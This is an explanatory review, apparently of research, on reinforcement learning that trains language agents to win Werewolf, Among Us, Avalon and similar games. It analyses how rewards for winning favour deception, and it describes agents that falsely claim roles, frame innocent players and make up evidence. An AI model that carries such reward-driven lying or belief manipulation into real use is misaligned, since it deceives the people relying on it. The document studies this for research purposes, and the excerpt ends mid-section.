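# Reinforcement learning that trains language agents to win social deduction games

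## The games and the training methods

In social deduction games, some players have secret roles and win by keeping them hidden. This hidden side is a minority whose members know from the start who belongs to it. The uninformed majority has only talk, votes and whatever its members see, and it wins by finding the hidden players. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) traces Mafia, the best-known early example, to Dimitry Davidoff in 1986. Werewolf adds special roles to Mafia, and the video game Among Us sets the same conflict on a map with rooms.

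Since 2023 researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on social deduction games. The model plays and receives a score, and the training program then adjusts it to make the behavior that led to good scores more likely. Players on the hidden side seldom win by being candid, so rewarding the model for winning may also reward it for deceiving.

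### A round of Werewolf

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers without powers. Players draw their roles in secret, but the werewolves know each other. At night the werewolves choose a player to kill, the seer checks whether one player is a werewolf, and the doctor protects one player without knowing the werewolves' target. In the morning everyone learns who died, if anyone did. The survivors speak once each in a fixed order and then vote simultaneously. The player with the most votes leaves the game without revealing their role. The villagers, seer and doctor win together once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win as soon as they equal the others in number.

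Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Emil, Farah and Goran play Werewolf. Ben and Farah are the werewolves, Carla is the seer and Dev is the doctor. On the first night, the werewolves kill Ana, Dev protects himself, and Carla checks Ben and learns that he is a werewolf.

Ben speaks first in the morning, saying that he is the seer and that he checked Goran and found him innocent. Carla replies that she is the seer and Ben is a werewolf. Dev sides with Carla but doesn't reveal that he is the doctor, because the werewolves would kill him next. Emil finds Ben more convincing and says Carla is probably a werewolf. Farah says that at most one of them can be the seer, and that Carla claimed the role only after Ben did, which looks to her like a werewolf panicking. Goran, whom Ben has just cleared, sides with Ben. The players vote Carla out, four to two. Five players remain, including two werewolves, who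 will win if their kill the next night succeeds.

Carla spoke after Ben only because she sits after him. But nobody at the table can prove that Ben lied, and voting Carla out doesn't reveal the lie because her role stays secret.

### How the other games differ

In Among Us, players can check each other's statements against what they have seen. Crewmates, the majority side, walk between rooms and complete tasks while one or more imposters try to kill them, and discussion starts when somebody reports a body. Players see everything that happens in the room they are in, so a crewmate can contradict an imposter who falsely claims to have been in the same room. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, chose the game for this reason, because Mafia players cannot refute each other's statements. Crewmates can also win by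 finishing their tasks, without persuading anyone.

One Night Ultimate Werewolf has only one night, one discussion and one vote, and some players can swap roles during the night. In the rules given in *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the robber may swap roles with another player and look at the new role, while the troublemaker may swap two other players' roles without looking at them. A player can therefore end up on the werewolf team without knowing it, and can misstate their own role in good faith.

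No player is eliminated in Avalon. Players propose small teams for a series of missions and vote on each proposal, and the chosen team members secretly help or sabotage the mission. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closely related game Resistance, which has five missions. One sabotage card makes a mission fail, and the spies win if three missions fail. Avalon adds Merlin, a member of the good majority who knows which players are evil and must hide his role from them. If the evil side fails to win through missions, its Assassin can still win the game by correctly naming Merlin, a role that *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a test of reading other players.

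### Prompting, imitation and reward

A language model plays by reading a written account of the game so far and writing the next statement, vote or night action. The easiest way to improve its play is prompting, which changes the text it reads but not the model itself. For instance, He and colleagues had a stronger model write a strategy playbook for each game and put it in the smaller model's instructions.

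Supervised fine-tuning changes the model by training it to imitate examples. He et al. trained smaller models to reproduce the turns that three strong models had played in 292 games they won. This teaches the format and much of the style of competent play, but also whatever else the examples contain, including statements that didn't help win the game. Researchers often use supervised fine-tuning to get a model to a reasonable starting point before reinforcement learning, as Xu et al. also did.

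Reinforcement learning can train a policy without examples to copy. The policy is the model, or the part of a system, whose choices training adjusts. Sarkar and colleagues train the language model itself, so training can change anything it says. Xu and colleagues keep the language model fixed and train a small separate network to choose among several statements the model proposes. The policy plays complete games, called episodes, against a fixed model, a mixture of opponents, or copies and earlier versions of itself (self-play). During or at the end of each episode, the training program assigns a numerical reward. It then updates the policy by slightly changing its internal numerical settings, so that choices followed by higher rewards become more likely in similar situations.

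Each update achieves little, so training repeats the cycle many times. In the main run by He and colleagues, each update used 36 starting set-ups, each played eight times. They report their main results after 180 updates, or nearly 52,000 games. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same situation and scores each one against the group's average.

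A reward for winning places no value on speaking intelligible English, and a model can drift away from it. To prevent this, researchers add a KL penalty, a cost for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For each word or word fragment *w*, training aims at

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}$$

where π(w) is the probability that the policy gives to *w* in its context, π₀(w) is the probability under the reference model, and λ sets how much the difference matters. If the policy makes a word ten times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm is about 2.3. With λ at 0.02, the weight that He and colleagues chose, that word costs about 0.05. A single odd word is cheap, then, but a message full of them is expensive. When Sarkar and colleagues set the penalty too low, all their models trained by reinforcement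 learning abandoned English after a few rounds, filled the discussions with random fragments and stopped improving. The penalty holds the policy near the reference model's way of writing. It does nothing to keep the content true, because a fluent lie can be as probable as a fluent truth.

Some methods use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the player's side won. Zhang and colleagues give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, while Sarkar and colleagues give crewmates +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Other methods add smaller rewards. Xu and colleagues give 100 points for winning and subtract 100 for losing, but also give werewolves 5 points for a successful kill to speed up learning.

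An influence reward scores a message by how far it moves other players' beliefs, replies or votes. Suppose a researcher asks Goran how likely Carla is to be a werewolf, and he answers 50 percent just before Farah speaks and 70 percent afterward. An influence reward could credit Farah's message with that shift of 0.2, regardless of who wins. Under an outcome reward, the same message gets nothing until the game ends, and then it gets the same reward as everything else Farah did, including her choice of whom to kill. Working out whether Ben's claim, Farah's accusation or Emil's honest mistake won the game is the problem of credit assignment. Zhang and colleagues blame this problem for much of the instability they saw when they trained on outcomes alone, since a final result combines the effects of role inference, talk, votes and the other players' responses.

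### What counts as deception

*AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes deception by a language model as systematically producing false beliefs to accomplish a task, and judges truthfulness by whether the model accurately conveys the information it has received. This standard is workable for games because the researcher knows exactly what each player has received: its role, the night's events and the discussion so far. Saying that a model "knows" something then means that the information is in the text it reads, and implies nothing about its inner intentions. A confused model that invents a detail makes a different kind of error.

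Ben's claim to be the seer is a falsification, a statement that the speaker knows is false. Farah's attack on Carla is framing, which means accusing a player who the speaker knows is innocent. Its only checkable fact, that Carla spoke after Ben, is true. Emil also accuses Carla, but he does not know her role, so he is merely wrong. When He and colleagues label speeches, they likewise count an innocent player's wrong accusation as a mistake.

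Farah opens by saying that two people claim to be the seer and at most one can be. The remark is true, but it conceals that she knows which of the two is lying. It is a partial lie, a term Su and colleagues use for concealment (withholding relevant facts) and equivocation (avoiding the issue with vague or indirect language).

One speech can combine several kinds of deception. Xu and colleagues had a language model propose different things for a werewolf to say. In one proposal, the werewolf falsely claimed to be the seer and used that claim to accuse the player who was probably the real seer, which combines falsification and framing. In another, the werewolf cast suspicion on two other players, and in a third, it would politely listen for now.

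Players on the majority side also deceive. Dev hides that he is the doctor, for good reason. The crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained often made up evidence to get the real imposter voted out, so the majority side's wins can also depend on lies.

Researchers define lying differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia player says as a lie, presumably including a correct remark about who died last night. That definition may work for comparing whole games, but it cannot be used to measure how often mafia players lie. *WOLF* (2025) classifies each statement in Werewolf games as truthful or as an omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Its labels come partly from the speaking model's own private assessment, so their accuracy depends in part on how accurately the model reports on itself. He and colleagues instead had a second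 model label the speeches. They gave it every player's role and private information, but not the stage of training or the game's result, and discarded any label whose supporting quotation did not appear in the speech. In a sample of 40 labels they checked themselves, all 16 for framing and white lies were correct, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

Partial lies are the easiest to miss. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts deception into fabrication, omission and technically true statements that mislead, and finds that existing benchmarks overwhelmingly test for fabrication. A model that stopped inventing facts and began to mislead by omission would look more honest on most of them. Measuring style does not solve this problem either. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of generated dialogue in Chinese Werewolf, cautions that the earlier research behind its language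 measures does not validate them as measures of deception by language models.

### Three questions that a win rate cannot settle

Training might make deception more skilful, so that a given attempt fools more listeners or escapes detection more often. It might also make deception more frequent, or produce deception that transfers to new opponents, new games or tasks outside games. These effects don't always occur together. A policy could lie less often but more effectively, or become a much stronger werewolf against one opponent but behave as before everywhere else.

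Most training papers report win rates first, but win rates depend on much besides deceit, including the side a player is on. In the games that Xu and colleagues ran with people, a human playing with six other humans won 66 percent of games as a werewolf and 38 percent on the majority side. The rules account for a good part of that gap.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether deception was directly linked to winning. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2, which they had not trained for the game, and sorted deceptive statements into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Equivocation made up 91 percent of these statements, and none of the three forms predicted who won. Impostors won much more often when there were more of them, the crew won more often when more players were voted out, and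 the amount of talk made almost no difference. These results show that factors unrelated to deception can greatly affect who wins. They don't rule out that deception can help, since the study tested only one model, which seemed poor at lying.

*One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a model that plays every seat in Werewolf and learns from a reward for winning. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. Werewolves who survived to the end passed themselves off as members of the villagers' side in about 59 percent of interactions, compared with 35 percent for those who left earlier. Better disguise may have raised the win rate, but so may better night kills or better-coordinated votes. The survivors may also have disguised themselves more often simply because they lived longer and had more occasions to claim a false role.

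Kao and colleagues measured skill at deception by giving transcripts of Mafia games to a separate model, which had to name the two mafia players without being told any roles. It identified at least one of them in 52 percent of games between language models and 59 percent of games between humans, compared with about 40 percent expected from random guessing. They conclude that the models deceive better than people do. That conclusion is less certain than they suggest, because the models wrote about 110 words per message and the humans about six, and this difference in style may have affected the detector's accuracy. Still, using such a detector on the same model's games before and after training measures skill more directly than a win rate does.

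*Evolving Deception* (2026), which studies agents that bid for contracts, reports three measures of how often the agents deceive, separately from their win rate: the share of sessions with at least one falsehood, the average number of deceptive claims per session, and the share of conversational turns that contain a deceptive claim. An agent that tells a single decisive lie in every session scores high on the first measure and low on the other two.

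Testing for transfer requires opponents and tasks that the policy did not see in training. A policy that always trains against the same model can learn that model's particular weaknesses, which raises its win rate against that model even if it hasn't learned to deceive in general. He and colleagues therefore tested their policies against a second model that was not used in training, on three held-out games, and on the scenarios from AI-LieDar. In one such scenario, an assistant is selling a product and knows about a defect that the customer doesn't.

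## Why a reward for winning pays for deception

### A single vote

Farah, Dev and Emil are the last three players in a game of Werewolf. Farah is the only remaining werewolf, and the other two are on the majority side. One vote decides the game. Farah loses if the others vote her out and wins if Dev or Emil is voted out. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, her expected reward equals her chance of surviving the vote.

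Suppose nobody has any evidence. If Farah confesses, Dev and Emil vote her out. If she stays silent, the best they can do is eliminate one of the three at random, so she survives with probability two-thirds. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) showed that random elimination is the majority's best strategy when no player has the power to check others. Farah could also claim to be the seer and accuse Dev. Dev knows the accusation is false and votes against her, she votes against him, and Emil decides. Her chance of surviving is the probability that Emil believes her, so lying is better than silence only if that probability is above two-thirds.

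Now suppose Dev is the seer, checked Farah last night, and tells Emil that she is a werewolf. Suppose also that if Farah doesn't answer, Emil always sides with Dev, because he has heard only Dev's accusation. Her only chance of winning is then to accuse Dev in return.

| What Farah does | Her chance if nobody has evidence | Her chance if Dev has exposed her |
|---|---|---|
| Confesses | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent | 0.67 | 0 |
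| Accuses Dev, and Emil believes her half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuses Dev, and Emil believes her four times in five | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A lie that Emil believes half the time is a mistake in one situation and the best move in the other. Training can teach a policy this difference without any concept of lying. Suppose a policy plays Farah's part eight times after Dev has exposed her. It stays silent in four games and loses them all, and it accuses Dev in the other four and wins two. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward, as GRPO does, gives each win +0.75 and each loss −0.25. The accusations then average +0.25 and the silences −0.25, so the update makes accusing Dev more likely.

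In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had ten language models play a game very close to this one, without training them for it. In their Mini-Mafia, the detective always learns who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing has the deciding vote. Over 14,000 games, mafiosos whom the detective had exposed almost always accused the detective in return, whether or not it worked. The outcome depended heavily on which model played the villager. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in that role 85.7 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6 percent of the time, which is about chance.

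Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is ahead by 1, the mafioso wins 50 percent of games when *v* is 0, 27 percent when it is 1 and 12 percent when it is 2. But a responsive listener isn't necessarily a sceptical one. If the mafioso is the more convincing speaker, a higher *v* makes the lie work better. The formula is a simplification, though it predicted held-out combinations of models fairly well, with an error 77 percent lower than that of always guessing 50 percent.

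### What talk is worth in equilibrium

The example vote above assumes Emil's trust. Jin and colleagues looked for the perfect Bayesian equilibria of a small version of One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Such an equilibrium specifies each player's strategy and beliefs. Each strategy must be the best one available, given that player's beliefs and the others' strategies. In every situation that equilibrium play can reach, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The definition leaves beliefs open in situations that equilibrium play never reaches.

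The game has two werewolves and one robber. At night the werewolves see each other, so they know the third player is the robber. The robber then keeps its card or swaps it with a werewolf's. A robber that swaps becomes a werewolf, and the player it swapped with joins the village team without knowing it. All three then vote. Each player wins or loses with the team they end up on, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

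Without discussion, the game has an equilibrium in which the robber swaps cards with a randomly chosen werewolf and then votes for that player. The original werewolves vote for each other. The player who lost the werewolf card therefore gets two votes and dies, and the two players who now hold werewolf cards win. The original robber always wins, for an expected score of 1. Each original werewolf wins half the time, for an expected score of 0. A werewolf who voted for the robber instead would average −1/2.

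With discussion, the robber can say something about the night before the vote. Let α be the probability that the werewolves then assign to the robber not having swapped at all. Jin and colleagues find equilibria of the vote in which the robber's expected score depends only on α:

$$1 + \frac{1}{2\alpha} - \frac{1}{4\alpha^2}$$

The score is −1 at α = 1/4, 0.25 at α = 1/3 and 1 at α = 1/2. These equilibria exist only for α between 1/4 and 1/2, and they limit how unevenly the werewolves can divide the remaining probability between the two swaps. At α = 1/3, for example, each swap must have a probability between 0.25 and about 0.42.

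Whether or not the robber swapped, it does best if the werewolves think the two possibilities are equally likely. A reward for winning therefore favors whatever statements produce that belief, and an honest account will produce it only by luck.

This is a good argument for an incentive to manipulate beliefs, but it doesn't show that lying works against players who reason well. The robber already scores 1 without discussion, so talk can only make the robber's position worse or restore it. The analysis also assumes what the werewolves believe after the discussion, instead of deriving it from what the robber says. If robbers told the same story whatever they had done, a werewolf who knew this would learn nothing from the story. Jin and colleagues note that the equilibrium without discussion survives if everyone ignores the talk. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *When Is a Game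 a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning terms as a channel that the agents ignore.

### An agent that learns which tactic to use

Jin and colleagues also trained an agent for a five-player version of the game. On each turn, a language model reads the discussion and writes an assessment of each player's role. Another model converts this text into 1,536 numbers. A policy, the only part that training changes, uses these numbers to pick one of six tactics. The language model then writes a speech that follows that tactic.

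The tactics are evidence, accusation and defense, each in an honest and a deceptive version. Evidence means giving information about the game, accusation means saying that someone has a certain role or took a certain action, and defense means answering an accusation against the speaker or someone else. An honest speech has to agree with what the speaker knows or believes, and a deceptive one has to contradict it. This makes the choice between honesty and deception explicit, which is rare in this literature, but the six labels don't cover partial lies.

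The policy learned from 120 games that GPT-4 had played, three for each of 40 ways of dealing the roles, because playing its own games with language models was too slow. Each game had 15 speeches, which gave 1,800 choices of tactic. A choice scored 1 if the player who made it won, −1 if that player lost and 0 if the game was a draw. The problem of credit assignment remained, because all of a winner's choices scored the same whether or not they had helped.

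The training algorithm, conservative Q-learning, estimates a value *Q* for each tactic in each situation, meaning the reward a player can expect after choosing it. For each recorded choice it tries to reduce

$$\rho\left[\log\sum_{z}e^{Q(z)} - Q(z_{\text{rec}})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q(z_{\text{rec}}) - \text{target}\right]^2$$

where *z* runs over the six tactics and *z*<sub>rec</sub> is the one GPT-4 chose. The second part pulls the estimate toward a target built from the recorded reward and the estimated value of what comes next. The first part penalizes high estimates for tactics that GPT-4 didn't choose, because the data say little about how those would have turned out. The weight ρ was 4. The policy can improve on GPT-4's choices, but this penalty discourages it from straying far from them.

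GPT-4's choices were biased from the start. The instructions for the robber, for instance, said that "concealing and deceiving are encouraged" during the discussion. In the recorded games, players who started as werewolves chose a deceptive tactic in 75 percent of their turns, most often deceptive evidence. Robbers did so in 23 percent of turns, insomniacs, who look at their own card again at the end of the night, in 11 percent, and villagers, seers and troublemakers in 1 to 3 percent. Jin and colleagues suggest that robbers and insomniacs deceive more because they can discover that they have become werewolves. All these figures describe GPT-4 in the training data, so they don't show whether the trained policy chose deception more often.

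To test the policy, the researchers gave one seat in the five-player game to each of five agents in turn, with Gemini writing their speeches. The other four players formed beliefs but used no explicit tactics. Each win rate comes from 30 games.

| How the tested agent decided what to say | Win rate against Gemini players | Win rate against GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned directly from the discussion | 0.40 | 0.30 |
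| Formed beliefs first, with no tactic | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Formed beliefs, then used a random tactic | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Formed beliefs, then let the language model choose a tactic | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Formed beliefs, then let the trained policy choose a tactic | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Against Gemini, most of the gain came from choosing a tactic deliberately. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate by only another 0.08, or two to three games in 30, which could easily be chance. Against GPT-4 it added 0.13, which is still only about four games. The trained agent was also no better at avoiding suspicion against Gemini than the agent whose language model chose the tactic, since both received an average of 1.10 votes per game.

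In another experiment, all players on a team used the same agent. The trained policy helped the village team, whose members had mostly used honest tactics in the training data, more than it helped the werewolves. Jin and colleagues think this is because the rules already let werewolves win often.

The published examples do include some bold lies. In one, the real seer accuses the trained agent of being a werewolf, and the agent replies, as Farah did to Dev, that it is the seer and its accuser is the werewolf. But the robber took the agent's werewolf card during the night, so the agent is now on the village team and is accusing a teammate.

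### Listeners who expect lies

If werewolves often claim to be the seer, a sensible listener will trust such claims less. Suppose Emil thinks a speaker is equally likely to be the seer or a werewolf. Suppose also that a seer who has found a werewolf always says so, and that a werewolf makes the same claim falsely with frequency *f*. After hearing the claim, Emil should believe it with probability 1/(1 + *f*). That is 91 percent if werewolves lie one time in ten, and 50 percent if they always lie.

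Suppose that in the vote where nobody has evidence, Emil believes a speaker with exactly this probability. Farah's lie improves her chance of winning only if he believes her more than two-thirds of the time, which means werewolves must tell it in fewer than half of such games. If they tell it more often, a reward for winning favors silence.

Discounting protects Emil much less when Dev has exposed Farah. Even if every exposed werewolf accuses the seer in return, Emil faces two people making the same claim and can only guess between them. Farah survives half the time if she lies and never if she stays silent. A lie that everybody expects can still be worth telling, because it makes Emil suspect the honest seer too.

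More time would help Emil's side. In *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, Brand (2026) works out optimal play with one mafioso and one detective. If two players claim to be the detective, the villagers can vote out one of them at random and the other the next day. With five or more players, they have time for both votes, so a false claim is certain to lose. With four players, a false claim wins half the time, but behaving like an ordinary villager wins two times in three. The mafioso's best strategy by day is therefore to act exactly like a villager. That is still deception, since it hides the player's side, but it involves no false accusation or invented evidence.

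Brand's result depends on the villagers using cryptographic protocols, which let the detective send messages anonymously and prove later who sent them. Players who talk in ordinary English have no equivalent. The proof also covers only one mafioso, because if there were two, one could pose as a villager and the other as the detective.

A small fact that players can check may be enough to make lying useless. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two majority players and one hidden player elect one of the three, and that player's side wins. The hidden player only has to imitate the others, so the majority can do no better than pick at random and win two times in three. But if the two majority cards carry slightly different labels and everyone announces their label, the hidden player can only copy one of the labels or fail to give a valid one.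 If two announcements match, the third player must be on the majority side, and if one is invalid, the other two players must be. The majority can then always elect one of its own and win, however well the hidden player lies.

Economists have studied how listeners discount self-interested advice since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) modeled an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. The receiver knows the sender's motives, and sending a message does not itself affect either player's payoff. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value. This vague advice is still useful because the two players' interests partly overlap, whereas a werewolf and a villager have no common interest in the outcome.

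*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the sender with a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose reward is highest when the receiver chooses a number somewhat higher than the truth warrants. The receiver knows the algorithm's current policy and responds optimally to it. The algorithm learns to exaggerate, the receiver corrects for the exaggeration, and the algorithm changes its messages again. The language never stabilizes, but in simulations it stays highly informative, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. So a sender can learn from reward to exaggerate constantly without misleading the receiver much.

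The receiver in that model adjusts immediately. A language model used as a fixed opponent doesn't adjust between games, so a lie that works on it keeps working throughout training. With self-play, the listeners are trained too, and may learn to give less weight to the claims that werewolves make most often. Two training runs with the same outcome reward could therefore create quite different incentives to lie.

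The majority side can also gain from bluffing, as with the crewmates who made up evidence against the real imposter. In another example from Jin and colleagues, the trained agent is a seer who has seen another player's robber card. It hides its own role and makes up a story about what a third player did at night to cast suspicion on them, hoping to expose a werewolf. A reward for winning reinforces such a lie if it works. But when players on the majority side also make things up, listeners have less reason to believe a seer's next true report.

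### An incentive that training may not find

A reward can favor deception without the policy ever learning to deceive. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents on a game in which four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and a neutral green player harvests trees. Only the red soldier can see which team each player is on. The players can move and shoot but not talk, so they reveal their roles only through their actions.

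Some red agents received only the rewards of the game. Others also received an influence reward for making their true role look less likely:

$$-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{true}}(a)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a)\,P(z)}$$

Here π<sub>z</sub>(a) is the probability that a player with role *z* would take action *a*, and P(z) is the observer's current belief that the agent has that role. The agent estimates both from the observer's perspective. Suppose the observer expects a red player to take an action 10 percent of the time, and the average across all roles, weighted by P(z), is 20 percent. Taking the action halves the probability the observer assigns to the agent being red and earns a bonus of about 0.69. An action twice as likely from a red player as the average would reduce the reward by the same amount. The bonus made up roughly a quarter of the red agents' reward.

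With the bonus, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles, compared with 0.707 without it. Guessing from the number of players on each team would give 0.659, so the deceptive red agents left blue worse informed than if it had watched none of the game. But the first two figures each have an uncertainty of around 0.08, so the difference between them is uncertain. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss and 10 is a win, so misleading blue helped, but red still lost most of its games.

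Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though hiding its role should have helped it win. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful than they expected or too hard to discover. The green player became deceptive without any bonus, perhaps because red players imitated green ones and blue players started shooting at both.

These agents had to discover deception through trial and error in moving and shooting. Language models can already deceive before this kind of training. GPT-4 chose deceptive tactics in three-quarters of its turns as a werewolf before Jin and colleagues trained anything, so their reward only had to favor winning lies over losing ones.

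## Learning to choose among statements the model proposes

A language model that can already deceive may still choose badly when to do it. Xu and colleagues showed this kind of weakness in a simpler game by having GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times, telling it to work out the equilibrium before picking a move. It concluded every time that each move should have a probability of one-third, but it picked rock too often, so an opponent who always played paper would come out ahead. Xu and colleagues attribute this bias to the model's training text.

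The same bias weakens play in Werewolf. On the first night the werewolves know nothing about the other players' roles, so they should kill at random so that the doctor can't predict whom to protect. A language model playing as a werewolf was strongly biased toward killing player 0, the first on the list.

Xu and colleagues corrected such biases by training a small network to choose among the language model's suggestions, leaving the model itself unchanged. Two later systems also retrain the model that writes the statements.

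### Three candidates and a small network

The agent first sorts its information. It treats deaths, votes and its own night actions as facts. For every other player, the language model predicts the most likely role and gives a confidence from 5 (a guess) to 10 (certain). The player's reliability score equals the confidence if they seem innocent, 11 minus the confidence if they are a suspected werewolf, and 6 if their role is unclear. The agent labels statements by players who score above 6 as potential truths and other players' statements as potential deceptions.

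Suppose the agent is playing as Emil and believes with confidence 9 that Carla is a werewolf. Her score is 2, so the agent groups her true report about Ben with the potential deceptions. Because the agent sorts statements by speaker rather than by content, one early misjudgment can discredit a player's later statements.

The language model then suggests three options. It lists all three at once for a vote or a night action, but it writes speeches one at a time, and each new speech must differ strategically from the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues stopped at three because further suggestions were increasingly similar.

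Another model converts the situation and each suggestion, including the private reasoning behind it, into separate lists of 1,536 numbers. The small network compares the situation with each suggestion and assigns every suggestion a probability, and the agent picks one at random using those probabilities. The agent can therefore learn to mix its choices, as players must do in rock-paper-scissors to avoid being predictable.

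The policy first learns to imitate language-model players, then trains with rewards, mainly for winning. Some of the smaller rewards relate directly to deception. Werewolves gain 5 points when the players vote out an innocent player and 1 point for each vote against an innocent player. The policy is therefore rewarded for misdirecting votes even in games it loses.

The choice of opponents also matters, because when a policy trains only against itself, each version can beat the last but lose to an older one. Xu and colleagues used population training, in which the policy plays with and against a varied group. In each game, the current policy took four seats and players drawn from the population took three. The population began with six language-model players with different instructions. One werewolf kept quiet and followed others' opinions, one posed as an active villager, and one accused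 people to create chaos. On the majority side, one player hid its role, one revealed it after learning something important, and one had no special instructions. Earlier versions of the policy joined the population as training went on.

### How much of the gain comes from talk

Training removed the biases that the researchers had looked for. The werewolves' first kill became almost random. The doctor's best move on the first night is to protect itself, since anyone else might be a werewolf. The trained agent did this 94 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the language model alone. When two players claimed to be the seer, villagers run by the language model alone abstained from voting 69 percent of the time, which makes it easier for the werewolves to get the real seer voted out. Trained villagers abstained much less often.

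In a tournament against four other designs, the trained agent did best as both villagers and werewolves. Against its werewolves, the other designs' villagers won 16 to 27 percent of games, while its own villagers won 30 percent. The closest rival also used reinforcement learning, but its policy picked from 13 fixed actions such as "claim to be the Seer", much as the policy of Jin and colleagues picked from six tactics. Fixed actions are easier to learn but leave out useful possibilities. A werewolf whose teammate is accused might defend the teammate, change the subject or join in, and none of the 13 actions reliably produced any of these responses.

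Xu and colleagues also recruited 160 people. In each game, one seat went to a person, the trained agent or a language model that sorted the information it received but had no trained policy. The other six seats went either to copies of the trained agent or to people.

| Who took the seventh seat | Majority side, with six trained agents | Werewolf, with six trained agents | Majority side, with six people | Werewolf, with six people |
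|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the policy | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

The trained agent did about as well as a person in every column, although the people knew which player was the AI. Compared with the untrained version, it gained 13 points as a werewolf among people and 7 on the majority side, with an uncertainty of 5 to 8 points on each figure. Its 70 percent win rate as a werewolf among its own copies mostly reflects how far the rules favor werewolves, since all seven players in those games are the same agent.

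Another experiment separated talk from the rest of the game by using the trained policy only for votes and night actions. Each version played against the full agent.

| What the trained policy chose | Majority side | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 61% |
| Votes and night actions | 28% | 66% |
| Votes, night actions and statements | 30% | 70% |

Better statements added 4 points for the werewolves and 2 for the majority side. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because villagers can be honest, while werewolves have to make up something convincing. That is plausible, but each figure has an uncertainty of 3 to 5 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, the werewolves gained slightly more from better kills and votes than from better statements.

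There are signs that the policy made the agent better at lying. The language model sometimes said that it was a werewolf, apparently mixing its private reasoning into its speech. It also contradicted its own lies, for instance by claiming to be the doctor on the first day and saying on the second that it had learned nothing in the night. With three suggestions to choose from, the policy could often avoid these mistakes. In one published game, the agent is a werewolf who speaks last on a day when nobody has claimed to be the seer. It claims the role and accuses an innocent player, and nobody can answer before the vote. In another, the seer has exposed the agent's teammate, and the agent votes against that teammate to look trustworthy. These examples show that the agent can make such moves, but not whether training made them more common.

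In principle, a researcher can check this easily, because the network gives a probability to every suggestion, including the lies the agent passed over as well as the ones it told. The suggestions also limit what training can do. If the language model suggests a false claim to be the seer in only one situation out of five, the agent can tell that lie at most 20 percent of the time, however strongly the reward favors it. If the lie is always among the three suggestions, training can raise its frequency from one in three, the rate under random choice, to 100 percent.

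Training cannot teach the agent to choose an honest statement if all three statements the model proposes are misleading. In Xu and colleagues' example, the werewolf's most harmless option is to listen politely for now, but its private reasoning is that staying quiet will make the others suspect each other.

The language model itself never changes, so without the network it behaves exactly as before. However, the network can help other models win more often without further training. After Xu and colleagues trained it on suggestions from GPT-3.5, it raised GPT-4's win rate from 23 to 35 percent and that of the much weaker LLaMA-7B from 14 to 19 percent.

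### Turning free speech into a finite game

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) try to remove the limit imposed by fixed suggestions. They illustrate this limit with a version of rock-paper-scissors that adds two moves, Spock and lizard. At equilibrium, each of the five moves has a probability of one-fifth. An agent that considers only rock, paper and scissors can at best play each of them a third of the time. An opponent who always plays Spock, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper, then wins two rounds out of three.

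Their method, latent space policy optimization, repeats a cycle of three steps. The first sorts free-form speeches into a small number of strategies. A language model, Llama-3-8B, plays 1,000 games against itself, writing three candidate speeches at each turn and delivering one at random. An embedding model turns every speech into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups speeches whose numbers are close together. Each role has its own groups. The first cycle uses three for werewolves and two for every other role, and each later cycle adds one per role.

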